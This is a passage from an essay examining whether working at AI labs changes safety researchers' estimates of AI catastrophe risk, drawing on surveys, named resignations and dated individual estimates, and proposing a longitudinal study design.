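The 17 people who didn't name an employer gave higher estimates than most of those who did. Some may have worked at OpenAI and preferred not to say. As an invented example, if six people named OpenAI and averaged 21 per cent, and four of the 17 also worked there and averaged 45 per cent, the average for all ten OpenAI respondents would be about 31 per cent.

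The choice of outsiders can reverse the result. Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett surveyed AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020 and published an account in 2021. Of the 135 people they contacted, 75 (56 per cent) replied. The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10 per cent, and the mean was 23 per cent. They did not send the survey to OpenAI or DeepMind, so it doesn't directly measure the views of lab staff, but it does provide another group of outsiders for comparison. OpenAI's 26 per cent is high next to this group's median of 10 per cent. Machine-learning researchers in general were less worried still. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5 per cent.

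The questions in the two safety surveys also differed. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett included misuse of AI, which should have raised their figures. But they made people choose from a list with fourteen options below 10 per cent and only two above 90, which may have made low answers seem more normal. Bensinger let people write any number, but some respondents knew he was very worried himself and may have leaned towards his view.

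Outsiders' guesses about other people's views can be far off, too. Before the results came out, a reader of Bensinger's *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* guessed that people outside MIRI would put the total risk from AI at about 10 per cent on average. The respondents outside MIRI who named an employer gave an average estimate of 28 per cent for only part of that risk. This is a reason to be cautious about general impressions of what lab staff believe, including the impressions of the anonymous advisers who thought lab work made people optimistic.

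Both surveys promised respondents anonymity, which should bring the answers closer to private belief. In the comments on Bensinger's results, one person recalled feeling uneasy about giving their true estimate of 65 per cent in the 2020 survey because they expected reputable colleagues to say 10. The same person had noticed giving unusually low estimates of how soon powerful AI would arrive when talking to people who might find high ones off-putting. Lab employees may well feel similar pressure. But another commenter pointed out that if fear of seeming strange explained the low public estimates, earlier anonymous surveys should have produced high ones, but three had produced notably lower figures than Bensinger's.

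The 2020 survey contains one finding about individuals changing their minds. In it, 69 per cent of respondents said that since their first year in the field they had lowered their probability for the scenario in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which a single AI system quickly becomes powerful enough to dominate the world. They were relying on memory, and some may have become more worried about other scenarios instead. Still, a lab employee who made the same change over the same years would have looked like a clear case of co-option, even though most of these respondents made it without working at a lab.

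In 2017, Bensinger expected at least 80 per cent of safety researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and two university groups to put more than a 10 per cent chance on a permanent and drastic loss caused by unsolved technical safety problems. In his 2021 survey, 11 of the 19 researchers in roughly that group (58 per cent) did so on a similar question. He suspected that the field had shifted, but nobody had run the survey in 2017, so his forecast may also have been wrong when he made it.

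### Leaving OpenAI, for several reasons

Departures provide information that averages don't, because a named person often explains why they left. The reasons can be less dramatic than the timing suggests. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in early 2021, around the same time as the founders of Anthropic. In *AMA*, a public question session that spring, he said he left largely because he wanted to do more theoretical work. He would probably have left sooner if Geoffrey Irving's departure hadn't left him managing the alignment team.

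Christiano added that the timing was not a complete coincidence. Many of the people he talked to at OpenAI had left, so he had less to gain by staying. He also felt it was an unusually good time to change his team's management, though he admitted this "might have been a rationalization". He still tentatively thought OpenAI was a good place for people who wanted to do applied alignment work. In a count of the 2020 and 2021 exits as protests against the company, his should probably be left out or given little weight. But OpenAI was already asking some departing staff to promise not to criticise it, so the reasons people gave in those years may be incomplete.

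People disagree about how large that wave of departures was. Jacob Hilton counted three from the main alignment team, and his critic wanted to include safety-minded engineers as well. Neither records how worried those who left were compared with those who stayed, so we can't tell from either count how far the departures lowered the average level of worry at OpenAI.

The researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 were more openly critical. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign the company's exit agreement, left that spring and said he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. Jan Leike, who had led its alignment work since 2021, resigned in May and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time, and he joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning.

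Leike's move shows why we should separate opinions about AI from opinions about an employer. He had lost trust in one lab, but he evidently still thought a safety researcher could do good work at another. His estimate of the danger from AI might not have changed.

Steven Adler, who left OpenAI in late 2024 after four years of safety work there, made a broader complaint in January 2025. He said he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development, and that when he thought about where to raise a family or how much to save for retirement, he wondered whether humanity would make it that far. In February 2026, Axios' *AI+* described experts at several companies raising the alarm, some by resigning. One researcher left Anthropic partly to write poetry, which shows that people can leave for several reasons at once.

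Coxon, who resigned that September, had spent three years on capabilities work, researching how to train AI models. The most widely read warning of the year therefore came from someone critics had usually seen as part of the problem. This is consistent with the hope that worried people at a lab can influence their colleagues, but Coxon might have been worried before joining.

### What resignations leave out

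These cases show that not everyone who takes a lab job eventually stops caring. Adler was frightened after four years, and Leike was still willing to criticise OpenAI in public after three. But we can't use public resignations to estimate how many researchers become less worried. Suppose two labs each hire 100 worried researchers. At the first, 60 sincerely become calmer, and 10 of the other 40 resign with a public warning. At the second, nobody becomes calmer, and 10 resign with a public warning. Newspapers would report ten resignations from each lab, but the 60 changes of mind would mostly go unreported, because people who become calmer rarely write about it and few journalists would cover it.

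People who leave have to justify their choice too. Someone who has given up a large salary and upset old colleagues may find it comforting to decide that the danger is even greater than they had thought. If Ruth raised her estimate from 20 to 30 per cent the month after she resigned, we should be as suspicious of the rise as we would be of a fall the month after she joined.

Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that at AI developers "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Nolan. This pattern could hold even if working at a lab gradually calms people down, because the early recruits may have been unusually worried to begin with. If they put the risk at 40 per cent when they arrived and later lowered their estimate to 30, while recent recruits started at 10 and stayed there, senior staff would still be the most concerned.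 Senior staff may also know more, or be freer to say what they think.

Nolan also mentions a letter from July 2026 in which more than 1,300 employees of leading labs called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. That is far more people than have ever resigned in protest, and it makes it hard to claim that lab staff are generally too comfortable or too frightened to express concern. The letter is less useful for measuring belief, because an employee can want such tools while thinking that disaster is unlikely, and nobody knows whether the signers would have signed before they took the job. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, worried about how their managers would react, or not seen the letter.

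### People who gave more than one estimate

A dated series of estimates from one person avoids the problem of changing membership entirely. Very few lab researchers seem to have published one.

Kokotajlo's estimates come close to a before-and-after comparison. The commenter who recalled Hubinger's 80 per cent also recalled that Kokotajlo's estimate was 65 per cent about two years before the thread, probably before he joined OpenAI in 2022, and thought it had since gone up. In June 2024, soon after leaving the company, Kokotajlo told *The New York Times* that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70 per cent. On these figures, he was no less worried after about two years at OpenAI. But people know his estimates because he became a prominent critic, so choosing him as a test case means choosing someone already known to have stayed worried.

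Christiano's record is longer and more mixed. *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal, 2019) described him in September 2019 as "relatively hopeful" that the arrival of advanced AI would go well. He was then on OpenAI's safety team and thought there was no good evidence for confident pessimism. In 2023, two years after he left the company, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent, according to *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*. He also gave a 46 per cent chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI.

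He might have held much the same view all along, though those who worry about lab jobs could say that he was hopeful while OpenAI paid him and alarmed once it stopped. "Relatively hopeful" meant compared with researchers at MIRI, and 22 per cent is also relatively hopeful next to MIRI's average of 80 per cent in Bensinger's survey. He might instead have changed his view because of evidence that everyone could see, as AI had advanced a great deal by 2023.

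His return to OpenAI produced better data. When he joined the board in September 2026, Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. He described the numbers as a rough way to show how big he thought the problem was. Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that two months later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He thought the risk would be significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions.

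The passage of time explains little of the difference. His September figures imply a risk of about 6 per cent a year in the second and third years, so moving the one-year window forward by two months would raise 4 per cent only to about 4.3. His loose wording matters more. Someone who still believed 4 per cent could fairly call it more like 10 than 1, since 10 is only two and a half times 4, while 4 is four times 1. But he also told Patel what had changed his view, including hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. He had probably become more worried, though it is unclear by how much.

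He had not become quieter either. He told Patel that AI developers should stop improving their training algorithms "right now" because their security was too weak to prevent theft. He added that OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently had "extremely unsophisticated actors" inside their systems. He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen. In his first two months on the board, he did roughly the opposite of what you would expect if the lab had co-opted him. But two months is a short time, and a famous board member has much more freedom than a junior employee. His new evidence about mathematics was also largely public, so he might have raised his estimate by the same amount if he had not joined the board.

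### A study that could answer the question

A study of whether lab jobs change safety researchers' beliefs would have to survey the same people before they join, while they work there and after they leave. It would also need a comparison group of similar researchers who declined lab offers. Everyone would answer the same precisely worded questions, such as how likely AI is to kill more than a tenth of humanity before 2040, and would give reasons each time.

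The comparison group matters because AI itself keeps changing. Suppose researchers who took lab jobs and researchers who declined them both started by putting the risk from AI at 20 per cent. Three years later, after a series of frightening incidents, those who took the jobs put it at 25 per cent and those who declined put it at 35. Each of the lab employees could truthfully say they have become more worried. Yet if the groups were otherwise alike, working at a lab has kept their estimates 10 percentage points lower than they would have been.

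Answers from people who had since left the lab would help show whether its influence or real learning had caused the gap. To check for learning, the researchers should also include many questions whose answers will be known within a year or two, such as whether a particular kind of safety training will still work on the next model.

People who decline a lab job may differ from those who accept in ways that affect how their views develop. For example, they may distrust companies more or have more friends who worry about AI. When a lab has two equally good candidates for one position, it could avoid most of this problem by choosing between them with a coin toss and asking researchers to follow both.

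To separate what people believe from what they say publicly, the study team would need to compare each person's private estimates, held by an independent body, with what that person published in the same months. The team would also have to keep contacting people who stopped replying, since the answers of employees who have grown uncomfortable with the questions may matter most.

Honest answers have become harder to get. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Coxon's resignation post drew over 110 million views and that many people took Hubinger's estimate for a public relations blunder or a marketing trick. An employee who saw that would have good reason to doubt any promise to keep their own estimate private. Axios also notes that inside a lab, "10 per cent" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, so the study would have to distinguish a person whose estimate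 had fallen from one who had started using numbers differently.

The study would also need a lot of people. Suppose individual estimates typically move up or down by about 15 points over three years for all sorts of reasons. The study would then need about 35 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average effect of 10 points by the usual statistical standard. For an effect of 5 points, it would need about 140 in each group. By Hilton's count, OpenAI had only 30 alignment researchers in 2022, so nobody could have detected a modest effect at a single lab in those years. Several much larger labs are now hiring, so such a study should be feasible.

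The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes what is probably the closest existing project, a three-year survey that repeatedly asks AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public for predictions. Participants have begun to revisit old questions, and the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports updates to the forecasts they made in 2025 of how AI will affect society by 2040.

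In the survey of May and June 2026, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* summarises, the panel also estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 10 per cent if AI progressed rapidly up to 2030, and at 2 per cent if progress was slow.

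The institute does not break down these answers by employer, and few of the panel's members are likely to be safety researchers. According to an early description of the panel, 20 of its 76 industry experts came from five large AI companies. They already worked there when they joined, so the panel has no record of what they believed before taking the job. It could still include a few people who move into or out of a lab before the panel ends, and their moves could be identified if the institute keeps track of where they work.
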